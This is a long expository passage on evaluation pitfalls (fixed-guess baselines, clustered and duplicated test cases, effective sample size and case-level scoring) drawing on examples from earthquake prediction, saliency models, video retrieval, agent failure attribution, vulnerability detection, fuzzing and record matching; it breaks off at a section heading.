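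Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, tested an automatic alarm on a worldwide earthquake catalogue. After each earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, it predicted another that large within 21 days and 50 km. Between 2000 and 2004 it predicted 320 of 2,013 earthquakes (16%), although the alarms covered at most 0.036% of the space and time in the study.

They also scored the rule more strictly, counting an earthquake only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. Predicting a main shock's smaller aftershocks therefore doesn't raise the score. They then applied a common significance test to the strict score. The test keeps the alarms and the earthquakes' locations fixed, shuffles the times among the earthquakes, and counts how many the alarms would have predicted by chance.

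| Catalogue | Earthquakes | Predicted | Predicted, strict count | Most in 1,000 shuffles, strict count | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, magnitude 5.5+ | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 | < 0.001 |
| 2004, magnitude 5.8+ | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004, magnitude 5.5+ | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 | < 0.001 |
| 2000–2004, magnitude 5.8+ | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 | < 0.001 |

The rule predicts earthquakes significantly better than chance at the 0.05 level in all four rows, though it uses only the fact that earthquakes come in bunches. Shuffling preserves the bunching in space, because every earthquake keeps its location, but destroys the bunching in time. It also treats the alarms as independent of the earthquakes, when in fact the alarms would have come at other times if the earthquakes had.

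Published claims have rested on similar assumptions. In 1999 Kossobokov and colleagues reported predicting four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with statistical significance "beyond 99%". Luen and Stark object that the calculation ignored clustering in time. They show that the significance figure cannot rule out clustering as the explanation for the four successes, but not that clustering was the explanation.

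### Removing aftershocks from the catalogue

Evaluators usually fix this by removing aftershocks before testing, which seismologists call declustering. The most common method deletes every smaller earthquake that follows a larger one within a certain time and distance, and these limits can depend on the larger one's magnitude. Researchers then often treat the remaining events as independent.

The result depends on what counts as an aftershock. Luen and Stark counted successes twice for the same 2,013 alarms, changing only which earthquakes were eligible, and the number fell from 320 to 85. Even the stricter count includes foreshocks followed by a larger earthquake and some aftershocks that were larger than the aftershocks just before them. The time limit also matters, since an aftershock 25 days after the main shock counts as a new event under a 21-day limit but is excluded under a 30-day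 limit.

Limits that are too generous delete unrelated earthquakes and can leave a catalogue more evenly spaced than random events would be. A forecaster who predicted quiet after every large earthquake would then look skilled. There is no natural place to set the limits, because nobody can tell whether an earthquake is a main shock or a foreshock until later, if at all.

Luen and Stark describe a 2001 study in which Shi, Liu and Zhang used a declustered catalogue to evaluate official Chinese earthquake predictions. They divided the study region into 3,743 cells and scored the predictions with Peirce's 1884 formula, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They then compared this score with the scores of three kinds of random prediction. Two of these accounted for clustering in space by favouring cells with many past earthquakes, but none used any clustering in time that remained after declustering.

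The alternative is to keep the whole catalogue and use a reference that already contains clustering. Luen and Stark recommend comparing predictions with simple rules such as the automatic alarm on the earthquakes that actually happened. At equal alarm coverage, the method that predicts more of them is better. A more detailed reference is a statistical model in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby:

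expected rate = background rate + Σ (effect of size × decay with time × decay with distance),

where the sum runs over all past earthquakes. Seismologists call one widely used family ETAS, for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. A new method then shows skill only if it gives the earthquakes that occur a higher probability than this model does.

Luen and Stark distrust statistical models as a basis for such tests because large earthquakes are too rare to show which model is right. The automatic alarm avoids that problem, but the evaluator must still choose its time limit, distance and magnitude. Bad choices make the alarm easy to beat, so it is safer to tune these settings on earlier years.

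### A neural network for aftershock locations

In August 2018 DeVries and colleagues published a neural network in *Nature* that forecasts where a main shock's aftershocks will occur. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes how they divided the area into cells and labelled a cell positive if it contained at least one aftershock. The network's inputs were 12 numbers derived from the estimated change in stress in each cell. Its ROC AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb failure stress, the classical physical criterion.

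*One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reproduced this result and then matched it with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single neuron.

| Model | Inputs | Free parameters | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues' network | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | Sum of absolute stress components | 2 | 0.85 |
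| One neuron | Distance from the fault rupture and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model needs no stress calculation. With r for the distance and d for the slip (how far the two sides of the fault moved), both in metres, the probability of an aftershock in a cell is

1 / (1 + exp[−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)]).

This probability is 50% at a distance of 24 km for a slip of one metre, and at 49 km for a slip of four metres. The forecast is therefore a band around the fault that widens with the square root of the slip.

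Distance is good information for forecasting aftershocks. It is a surface cue only when the question is whether the network learned something new about stress. Comparing the network with Coulomb stress alone could not show this, because a much simpler reference scores far higher.

The AUC also depends on how much empty land the map includes. Doubling the number of empty cells by adding distant ones that a model ranks below every aftershock cell would raise an AUC of 0.85 to 0.925 without any improvement near the fault. Precision was low for the network and both one-neuron models. Only 5.4% of the cells they gave a probability above 50% contained an aftershock.

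DeVries and colleagues had themselves shown that a few simple stress measures explained most of the network's performance. Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same team had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for those measures in 2017. Deep learning therefore did not improve the AUC on this dataset.

### Where people look in a picture

Saliency models predict which parts of a picture people will look at. Researchers record where people look with eye trackers and score the models by ROC AUC, counting the points that someone looked at as positive and other points as negative. People tend to look near the centre, partly because photographers put their subjects there, so predicting the same blurred blob in the middle of every picture scores well. According to *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016), this often outscores some saliency models.

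Shuffled AUC removes this advantage by drawing the negative points from places where people looked in other pictures, rather than from the whole picture. Most of these points are also near the centre, so a central blob can no longer separate positives from negatives. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) gives the blob's score as 50%, the same as chance. On the same benchmark, the Deep Gaze I model scored 71.7% and the best earlier model 67.9%.

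However, *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) objects that shuffled AUC does more than deny credit for the centre. It penalises a model for predicting, correctly, that people will look there. Suppose we divide a picture into three zones of equal area:

| Zone | Looks in this picture | Looks in other pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |
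| Middle | 30% | 25% | 1.20 |
| Edge | 10% | 5% | 2.00 |

A map that ranks the zones in the true order (centre, middle, edge) has an ordinary AUC of 0.67 but a shuffled AUC of 0.445, which is below chance. Reversing the order raises the shuffled AUC to 0.555. Shuffled AUC is highest when a map ranks places by the ratio in the last column, which puts the edge first even though only a tenth of the looks land there. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) also warns that the metric may favour "anti-center" predictions.

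Ordinary AUC measures how well a model predicts where people will look, while shuffled AUC measures how well it predicts what sets this picture apart from the others. *DeepGaze II* (2016) therefore submitted two sets of maps to the benchmark, one with the centre bias and one without. The centre bias is a real part of how people view pictures, so if the goal is to predict where they will look, it makes more sense to report ordinary AUC next to the score of the central blob.

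### Finding a moment in a video

In video-moment retrieval, a system is given a video and a sentence such as "a person opens the door" and must mark when this happens. An answer usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true interval is more than half the total time the two intervals cover together. Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, examined two popular datasets, Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions. In both, many moments start at the very beginning of the video, and in Charades-STA they typically last about 20% of its length.

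Under this scoring rule, a fixed guess can be correct without matching the moment exactly. A guess that covers the first 20% of a video is correct for every moment that starts at the beginning and lasts between 10% and 40% of the video. A guess that covers the whole video is correct for every moment longer than half of it.

Otani and colleagues built three baselines that don't use the video. The simplest picks the most likely interval from the training data. The second also uses the first verb in the sentence, since moments with "open" tend to come at the start and moments with "leave" at the end. The third is a neural network that takes the whole sentence as input. On Charades-STA, the verb baseline beat several published deep-learning systems, including ACRN, CTRL and ABLR. On ActivityNet Captions, the sentence network came close to the best system. Random intervals scored 10.8% and 13.6%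 on the two datasets, so a system could score several times higher than chance without using the video.

A system may outscore these baselines without using what happens in the video. To check this, Otani and colleagues cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, which moves the events but leaves the expected answers unchanged. The score of one system, SCDM, dropped sharply on Charades-STA but hardly changed on ActivityNet Captions. The score of another, 2D-TAN, changed little on either dataset, and 67.9% of its answers on ActivityNet Captions did not change at all. Where shuffling had little effect on the score, the systems might still have used some general property of the video, such as its setting, but they were not locating the event.

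They also asked five people to mark each moment in a sample of the videos.

| | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five people, chosen at random | 42.8% | 35.4% |
| The person who agreed most with the others | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| SCDM | 51.7% | 35.5% |
| 2D-TAN | 39.7% | 44.8% |

The best system on each dataset did about as well as the most typical person. This is weak evidence of human-level understanding, because the systems had learned from the training data where the answers usually lie, while the people had only the video and the sentence. The people also disagreed with one another, and the scoring accepts only one moment per sentence, even though some videos contain several that fit.

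### Which step caused an agent to fail

In a newer kind of benchmark, a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to identify the step that caused the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared several methods against rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. They built some of the test sets from runs on τ-bench. The others come from Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

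| Failed runs | Number | Best of the three fixed guesses | Its accuracy | Best method they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | 110 | last step | 96% | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | last step | 88% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | last step | 67% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | last step | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | last step | 12% | 17% |
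| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | first step | 16% | 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 120 | middle step | 5% | 3% |

The high scores in the first three rows come mainly from a labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each τ-bench run to find the first step after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result. In a larger set of 596 failures by the 8B agent, only 66 (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human, and the label marks where it gave up, which is by definition at or near the end. Also, 14 of the 8B agent's 34 airline failures have only one step, so any valid guess is right. The accuracy of always naming the last step falls to nearly chance on failures where replay confirmed the labelled step.

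The same convention partly explains the methods' low scores. Naagarajan and Streif also tried a Mistral model as judge, which identified 41% of the labelled steps on the 34 airline runs. With the instruction that the point of giving up counts as the decisive step, it identified 85%. Without that instruction, it apparently picked an earlier cause, which may be more useful to a developer.

They propose reporting positional lift, a method's accuracy minus that of the best fixed guess. They select the guess on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many splits, so that the guess isn't chosen on the data used for the comparison. Some published methods still do much better than a fixed guess. The best published accuracy on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When is 52%, against 16% for always naming the first step. On the hand-crafted part, however, the best result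 in the benchmark's original 2025 paper was 8.8%, less than the 12% for always naming the last step.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found strong position effects in Who&When Pro, the successor to the Who&When benchmark, whose makers inserted an error into each run. A rule that always names either the last or the second-to-last step, whichever works better for that agent system, is right on 51.4% of 6,257 text runs. Its accuracy ranges from 0% to 79% across the eight systems, so the overall figure depends on how many runs each system contributes. On runs by two video agents, always naming the last step averages 63.3% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On AFTraj, another benchmark, always naming the best single turn is right 25.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4.1.

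In Who&When Pro's runs of the text-game agent ALFAgent, the error's position varies, but the recorded reasoning reveals it. An extra instruction introduced the error and the run then continued, but the later steps contain no recorded reasoning. The last step with reasoning is therefore the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, 41 points more than GPT-4.1. From this training, the small models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stops. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9.

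Researchers do not yet consistently report fixed guesses as baselines. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compares its method with simple adjustments that shift blame toward earlier steps. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a randomly chosen step as its lower bound, which is too low if the faulty steps cluster at predictable positions.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports no fixed-position baseline. The omission probably matters little for the strongest models it tests, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Five recent models score 43% to 52% on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and 25% to 39% on the hand-crafted part, well above the 16% and 12% that fixed-position guesses score. But the percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one run on the hand-crafted part changes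 the score by 3.6 percentage points.

The missing baseline matters more for the paper's main claim, which is that small models encode which step is faulty but do not identify it in their answers. With ordinary prompts, seven small models find at most 24% of the faulty steps on the algorithm-generated part. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations find 37% to 48%. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs, and activations can encode a step's position, so the classifiers may have learned where faults usually occur. Training the same kind of classifier on the step number alone would show how much of the gap comes from position.

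## Duplicate cases: counting each case once

Scoring by row weights each case by its number of copies. A system that recognises one copy usually recognises the rest, so it gets credit for the same case more than once. Similarly, a fixed guess about position can be right repeatedly when true events share a place or a time.

In the set of 1,000 transcripts, 45 of the 50 violations come from one user's campaign and the other five are unrelated. The table compares two detectors that raise no false alarms. The first matches only the campaign's wording, and the second catches only the five other violations.

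| | Catches only the campaign | Catches only the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by row | 45/50 = 0.90 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Recall by case | 1/6 = 0.17 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| F1 by row | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| F1 by case | 0.29 | 0.91 |

If case i has mᵢ rows, the detector catches a share rᵢ of them, and there are C cases in all, then

recall by row = Σ mᵢrᵢ / Σ mᵢ

recall by case = Σ rᵢ / C.

The score by row minus the score by case equals the covariance of mᵢ and rᵢ divided by the average number of rows per case. Copies therefore raise the score by row only if the detector does better on cases with many rows than on cases with few. If it does equally well on both, the two scores agree, but the score is still less certain than it would be if every row were a separate case.

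### Effective sample size

Suppose a test has n rows in cases of m rows each, and the results on any two rows of the same case have a correlation of ρ. Each row then has m − 1 companions, and each companion adds ρ times the variance of a single row. The variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent rows by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample size is n divided by this factor.

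A test of 1,000 questions in 50 groups of 20, with ρ = 0.5, has a design effect of 10.5, so it is only as informative as 95 independent questions. For an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points instead of 2.5. Writing more questions for the same 50 groups would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 100 here.

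When cases differ in size, Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ replaces m. For the 50 violations, that ratio is 40.6. If a detector always catches either all or none of the campaign, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 50/40.6, or about 1.2.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how much clustering matters on three tests of language models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text, and MGSM includes each maths problem in several languages. The last two columns follow from his figures.

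| Test | Questions | Groups | True standard error / naive standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but is nearly three times as informative, because it has more texts, fewer questions per text, and results that depend less on the text.

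An evaluator can get the right error bars without estimating ρ by resampling cases instead of rows. The evaluator draws C cases at random, with replacement, from the C cases in the data, keeps all the rows of each case drawn, and computes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method. To compare two systems, the evaluator should draw the same cases for both and compute the difference in their scores.

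The detector that detects only the campaign has a recall by row of 0.90, and the usual formula gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.98. Resampling the six cases gives an interval from 0 to 0.98, because a third of the resamples leave out the campaign and the detector finds nothing in them.

Resampling also fails when there are very few cases. If there are six cases and a detector catches them all, it scores 1 in every draw, so the interval has no width, although an exact binomial interval for the same result would be 0.54 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that clustered standard errors, the formula Miller recommends, are also unreliable on small tests. It compares them with a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate.

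### Nine sentences in 17,942 rows

An audit of a medical dataset from Rwanda shows that a dataset can have far more rows than distinct cases. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a classifier that labels a patient's message in Kinyarwanda as critical, urgent or routine. The specification required a million examples. A program generated them in 130 seconds by adding greetings, times and closing lines to a small stock of sentences.

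A later version of the dataset had 330,000 rows built from 165 phrases. Bayizere's test set had 17,942 rows, but these came from only nine sentences, of which four were critical, four urgent and one routine. A classifier that misclassified one critical sentence could therefore get thousands of rows wrong.

Bayizere's gate, a program that checks whether results are good enough for deployment, counts distinct sentences and resamples them to compute its intervals. It reports no result for a combination of language and urgency level that has too few sentences. On this set, it withheld results for 38 such combinations and reported no score at all.

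Power calculations give the required numbers. Showing that accuracy exceeds 82% takes 710 distinct sentences if the true accuracy is 86%, and showing that recall on critical messages exceeds 91% takes 365 critical sentences if the true recall is 95%. Even a classifier that labeled all four critical sentences correctly would have an exact 95% interval for recall from 40% to 100%. It would have to label 40 critical sentences without an error before the lower end of that interval passed 91%.

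Bayizere counts the 17,942 rows as nine observations, which is exact only if the classifier always treats all versions of a sentence alike. The audit did not estimate ρ. If ρ were only 0.1 and the nine sentences had equal numbers of rows, the effective sample size would be about 90, still far below 710.

The audit also shows why text similarity is not enough to find duplicates. Most medical complaints in the dataset have two phrasings, one for the patient and one for a relative. One pair translates roughly as "I have a fever and I have a rash all over my body" and "My child has a fever and a rash all over the body". In Kinyarwanda, the verb and the opening word change, so the two versions share no opening characters and only four of their ten distinct words. Their Jaccard similarity (shared words divided by all distinct words) is 0.40, below the 0.85 required by the dataset's rule for near-duplicates.

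A threshold low enough to catch this pair would probably also merge different complaints that share common words. Bayizere instead grouped the phrasings by the medical concept the authors had recorded for each. Someone with only the text could not have done this. Before the change, the two phrasings were in separate groups for 60 of the 61 concepts that had both, but Bayizere has published no script that reproduces this count.

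*KinyaMed* is a single-author preprint, and no clinician has checked its labels. Some of its figures also conflict. It reports that one sentence accounts for 8,975 of the 17,942 rows, but each sentence has only one label and the largest class has 8,962 rows. A discrepancy this small does not affect the main argument, which depends on the dataset having about nine distinct sentences rather than hundreds.

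### Duplicates in vulnerability detection

Researchers who train models to find security flaws in software usually take their examples from commits, the recorded changes to a program's code. They label a function vulnerable if a security fix changed it, and benign otherwise. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) examined four datasets and found that 17% to 99% of their data points were duplicates. In the real-world datasets, 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels were wrong.

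In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked what share of the vulnerable functions in a test set also appeared in the training set. In BigVul, a popular dataset, 12.7% did, and in CVEfixes, 18.9% did. DiverseVul's makers had already removed duplicates by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the text), but 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still appeared in the training set because copies with different spacing get different hashes.

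Ding and colleagues merged four datasets into a new one, PrimeVul. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function, hashed the result, and kept one function per hash. They also labelled a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed that function alone, or if a public vulnerability database pointed to it. They trained on the oldest 80% of the commits and tested on the newest 10%, without splitting any commit between the two.

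F1 fell sharply for all five models they trained.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.05. Four of the five models trained on BigVul scored lower.

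Ding and colleagues did not test how much each change contributed, but their figures limit how much duplicates could have contributed directly. If StarCoder2 had recognised every copied vulnerable function in BigVul's test set, removing those copies would have lowered its F1 from 0.68 to between 0.62 and 0.65. Exact duplicates in the test set therefore directly account for at most 6 of the 50 points it lost when trained and tested on PrimeVul.

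A lower base rate explains another part of the drop in F1. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 imply that between 4% and 8% of BigVul's test functions were labelled vulnerable. If the model's error rates stayed the same, lowering that share to 2.7% would reduce its F1 to 0.56 at worst.

The labels probably matter more. In a manual check of BigVul, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. If its benign labels are correct, a perfect vulnerability detector would flag a quarter of the labelled positives and nothing else, for an F1 of 0.40. StarCoder2 scored 0.68, so it must have learned to predict the labelling rule, either in addition to the presence of a flaw or instead of it. The effect of splitting by time is unknown. Splitting by time also keeps near-duplicates on the same side of the split, because developers often fix the same flaw in several functions in one commit.

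Separating these causes requires making one change at a time. *Security Vulnerability Dataset Quality Is Critical* (2025) did this for models that repair vulnerable code. It first removed duplicates shared by the training and test sets, then also removed copies of the same code with inconsistent labels. Every model's performance fell again when it removed the inconsistently labeled copies from the training set, so identical code had apparently helped the models even when its label was wrong.

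### Current models on PrimeVul's pairs

PrimeVul also contains pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one. In 2024, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.9% of the pairs right.

Seven newer general models did not do much better in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026), getting between 7% and 18% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. The table shows results for three of these models and two trivial strategies on a larger set of 1,000 pairs, almost half of them from PrimeVul.

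| | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Toss a coin for each function | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

None of the three models has a clearly better F1 than flagging everything, and none gets more pairs right than the coin. But the coin reverses as many pairs as it gets right. The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs equals Youden's J, which is 0 for the coin and 0.09, 0.16 and 0.22 for the three models, so the models have a little skill. They usually give both versions the same answer, which suggests that their answers depend on the code the two versions share.

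Specialised systems do better. *VulTriage* (2026) gives a language model extra information about the code and known types of flaw, and gets 147 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right (34%), with a J of 0.27. *Reva* (October 2026) reports an accuracy of 66% for its method with the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 64% for VulTriage. The comparison is loose because Reva's figure comes from cross-validation, not the test set.

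These scores measure how well a model judges a function in isolation. Ding and colleagues point out that even a person often cannot tell whether a function is vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program uses it. Low scores are therefore weak evidence about agents that can read and run a whole program.

### Crash counts in fuzzing

Fuzzers look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers try to count only "unique" crashes. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), the popular fuzzer AFL treats a crash as unique if the run took a path between two blocks of code that no earlier crashing run had taken, or did not take one that all earlier crashing runs had taken.

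Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, tested this rule on cxxfilt, a small programming tool. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique and ran them on later versions of the tool to see which repair stopped each crash. Nine repairs stopped all but about 100 of the crashes.

Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of the crashes, and every fuzzer run found all three. One of the other bugs caused only 2 crashes, and another only 10. A fuzzer can therefore get a very high crash count by repeatedly hitting the same easy bugs, while finding one more rare bug barely changes the count. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more unique crashes than the original but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

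A stricter rule compares the functions that were active when the program crashed. The evaluator takes the last few, often three to five, and counts crashes with the same list as one. On cxxfilt this reduced the count to 595, still 66 times the number of bugs.

The stricter rule also merges different bugs, since about 16% of the lists occurred with more than one bug. One bug caused only two crashes, and both had lists that also occurred with other bugs, so removing "duplicates" could have erased it. A long list of functions can split one bug into several because different parts of the program call the faulty function, but shortening the list can merge two bugs that crash in the same place.

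Klees and colleagues recommend testing fuzzers on programs with known bugs and counting how many of those bugs each fuzzer finds. *Magma* (2020) provides such a benchmark, with 118 real bugs in seven programs. It acknowledges that "bug" has no single formal definition, so someone still has to decide what counts as one.

### Pairs of records

In record matching, also called entity resolution, a system has to group the records that refer to the same person or thing, such as all the papers by one author. Evaluators often score it on pairs of records, with recall being the share of truly matching pairs that the system links.

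Counting pairs gives large groups even more weight than counting rows does, because a group of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) notes that 10 records make 45 pairs and 1,000 records make 499,500. An author with 1,000 papers therefore counts as much as 11,100 authors with ten papers each.

*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) compares 100 records in a single group, which contain 4,950 pairs, with 100 records in 50 groups of two, which contain 50 pairs. Suppose a database contains both sets, and a system correctly links the large group but leaves every other record unlinked. It makes no false links, so its precision is 1, but its recall depends heavily on how it is measured. The last column shows a trivial strategy that never links records.

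| Measure | What has equal weight | Recall of the system | Recall of linking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | each matching pair | 0.99 | 0 |
| B-cubed, by record | each record | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Reference record | each record except one per group | 0.66 | 0 |
| B-cubed, by group | each true group | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Exact groups | each true group, all or nothing | 0.02 | 0 |

B-cubed recall for a record is the share of its true group that the system put with it, counting the record itself. Evaluators can average this over records, or over groups as *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) does. Averaging over groups stops large groups from dominating the score, but a true group of two records still gets half credit when the system fails to link them. Linking nothing can therefore score almost as well as the system, so evaluators who average over groups should report that baseline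 too.

*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* instead picks one reference record per group and checks whether the system linked the others to it. A misplaced record then counts as one error, whatever the size of the group, unless it is the reference. In that case every other record in the group counts as an error, so the choice of reference can change the score.

### Scoring by case, step by step

1. Define the case before computing any scores. A case might be one campaign, one repaired bug or one medical complaint. Records of where each row came from are usually better evidence than the text.
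2. Find exact copies by removing irrelevant formatting and comparing hashes, then find near copies with a similarity measure. Check by hand some of the pairs just above and just below the threshold.
3. Put all the rows of a case on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. Match all predictions about the same true case to that case, and count them as at most one hit.
5. Decide how additional correct predictions and false alarms count, and state the rule.
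6. Report the score by row and by case, the number of cases, and an interval from resampling cases.

Grouping near copies is safer than deleting them. The two functions in a PrimeVul pair are near copies with opposite labels, so keeping only one function from each pair would remove the comparison that shows whether a model detects the repair. Treating the pair as one case keeps both functions and puts them on the same side of the split.

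Checking for identical text does not catch all the overlap between training and test sets. In an early version of Bayizere's dataset, none of the 114,321 test rows appeared word for word in the training set, but every one used a phrase that did appear there, so a model could have learned the label of every phrase during training.

Counting a case as found if the detector flags any of its rows brings back the problem with point adjustment. A detector that flags 5% of transcripts at random has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of the 45 from the campaign, so its expected recall is 0.19 by case, compared with 0.05 by row. This rule is reasonable only if one alert is enough to uncover the whole campaign. Otherwise, the evaluator can weight each row by one divided by the number of rows in its case, so that a detector gets credit for the share of each case it flags. This weighting returns the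 random detector's expected recall to 0.05.

How additional predictions are counted mainly affects precision. Suppose the detector from the first section, with 40 hits and 95 false alarms, finds all six cases.

| How the predictions count | Precision |
|---|---|
| Every flag separately | 40/135 = 0.30 |
| One hit per case, additional hits ignored, every false alarm counted | 6/101 = 0.06 |
| One hit per case, additional hits counted as false alarms | 6/135 = 0.04 |
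| One hit per case, false alarms also grouped (say, into 14 cases) | 6/20 = 0.30 |

Ignoring additional hits on the same case but counting every false alarm makes the detector look worse than it is, because hits are counted by case and false alarms by row. Counting the additional hits as errors makes sense if each one wastes a reviewer's time. If the evaluator groups the false alarms, the groups should come from the data, for example one per user, because a detector that could choose the groups might combine all its false alarms into one.

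### Frequent cases and similarity thresholds

The main objection to counting each case once is that frequent cases may deserve more weight. If the same campaign will make up 90% of next month's violations, a detector that recognises it will catch 90% of them, and the score by row is the better forecast of recall. If the campaign accounts for a share s of future violations, a detector that catches only the campaign has an expected recall of s, while one that catches every other kind has an expected recall of 1 − s. The first is the better choice only if s is above one half.

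The test set is a poor basis for estimating s, because the number of copies in it depends on how persistent one user was in one month. Logs from several months would give a better estimate, and the evaluator could then weight each kind of case by its expected frequency. For deliberate abuse, even a good estimate may become outdated, because a user whose trick stops working has a reason to try another.

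According to Bayizere, additional rows add more information than copies would when the versions of a sentence differ in grammar or content, not just in their greetings, or when the task is about the wording itself, such as identifying who wrote a text. In both situations ρ is lower, so the effective sample size accounts for the added information without a separate rule.

The choice of similarity threshold is a harder problem, as it is when seismologists decide which earthquakes count as aftershocks. Suppose the 45 campaign transcripts contain nine different wordings, and a loose rule based on topic would merge two of the five unrelated violations. The detector that catches only the campaign then has these scores:

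| Rows belong to the same case if | Cases | Recall by case |
|---|---|---|
| never | 50 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| their text is identical | 14 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| they use the same trick | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| they have the same topic | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Someone who wants a high score could choose the rule after seeing this table. Fixing the rule in advance prevents that, and reporting the score under several rules shows how much it depends on the choice. If two detectors rank in the same order under every plausible rule, their ranking does not depend on how the cases are divided. Grouping by similarity can also merge separate cases. If A resembles B and B resembles C, software that groups every linked pair will put A and C in the same case even if they have little in common, so the largest groups are most worth checking by hand.

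## Scoring only the informative subset

Scoring by case stops copies from dominating a test, but nearly all the distinct cases may still have the same label. An evaluator can then leave out the items that any default answer gets right and score only the rest, the informative subset. Whether this works depends on how the evaluator chooses the subset: by a condition known in advance, by the true labels, or by the mistakes of a baseline system.

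Suppose a keyword search picks out 200 of the 1,000 transcripts because they touch on restricted topics. These 200 transcripts include 48 of the 50 violations, all 40 of the detector's hits and 70 of its 95 false alarms. The table gives accuracy on this subset and on several others.

| Transcripts scored | Number | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 89.5% |
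| Found by the keyword search | 200 | 76% | 24% | 61% |
| Violations only | 50 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Violations and 50 random clean ones | 100 | 50% | 50% | about 85% |
| The detector's own mistakes | 105 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

### Conditions known in advance

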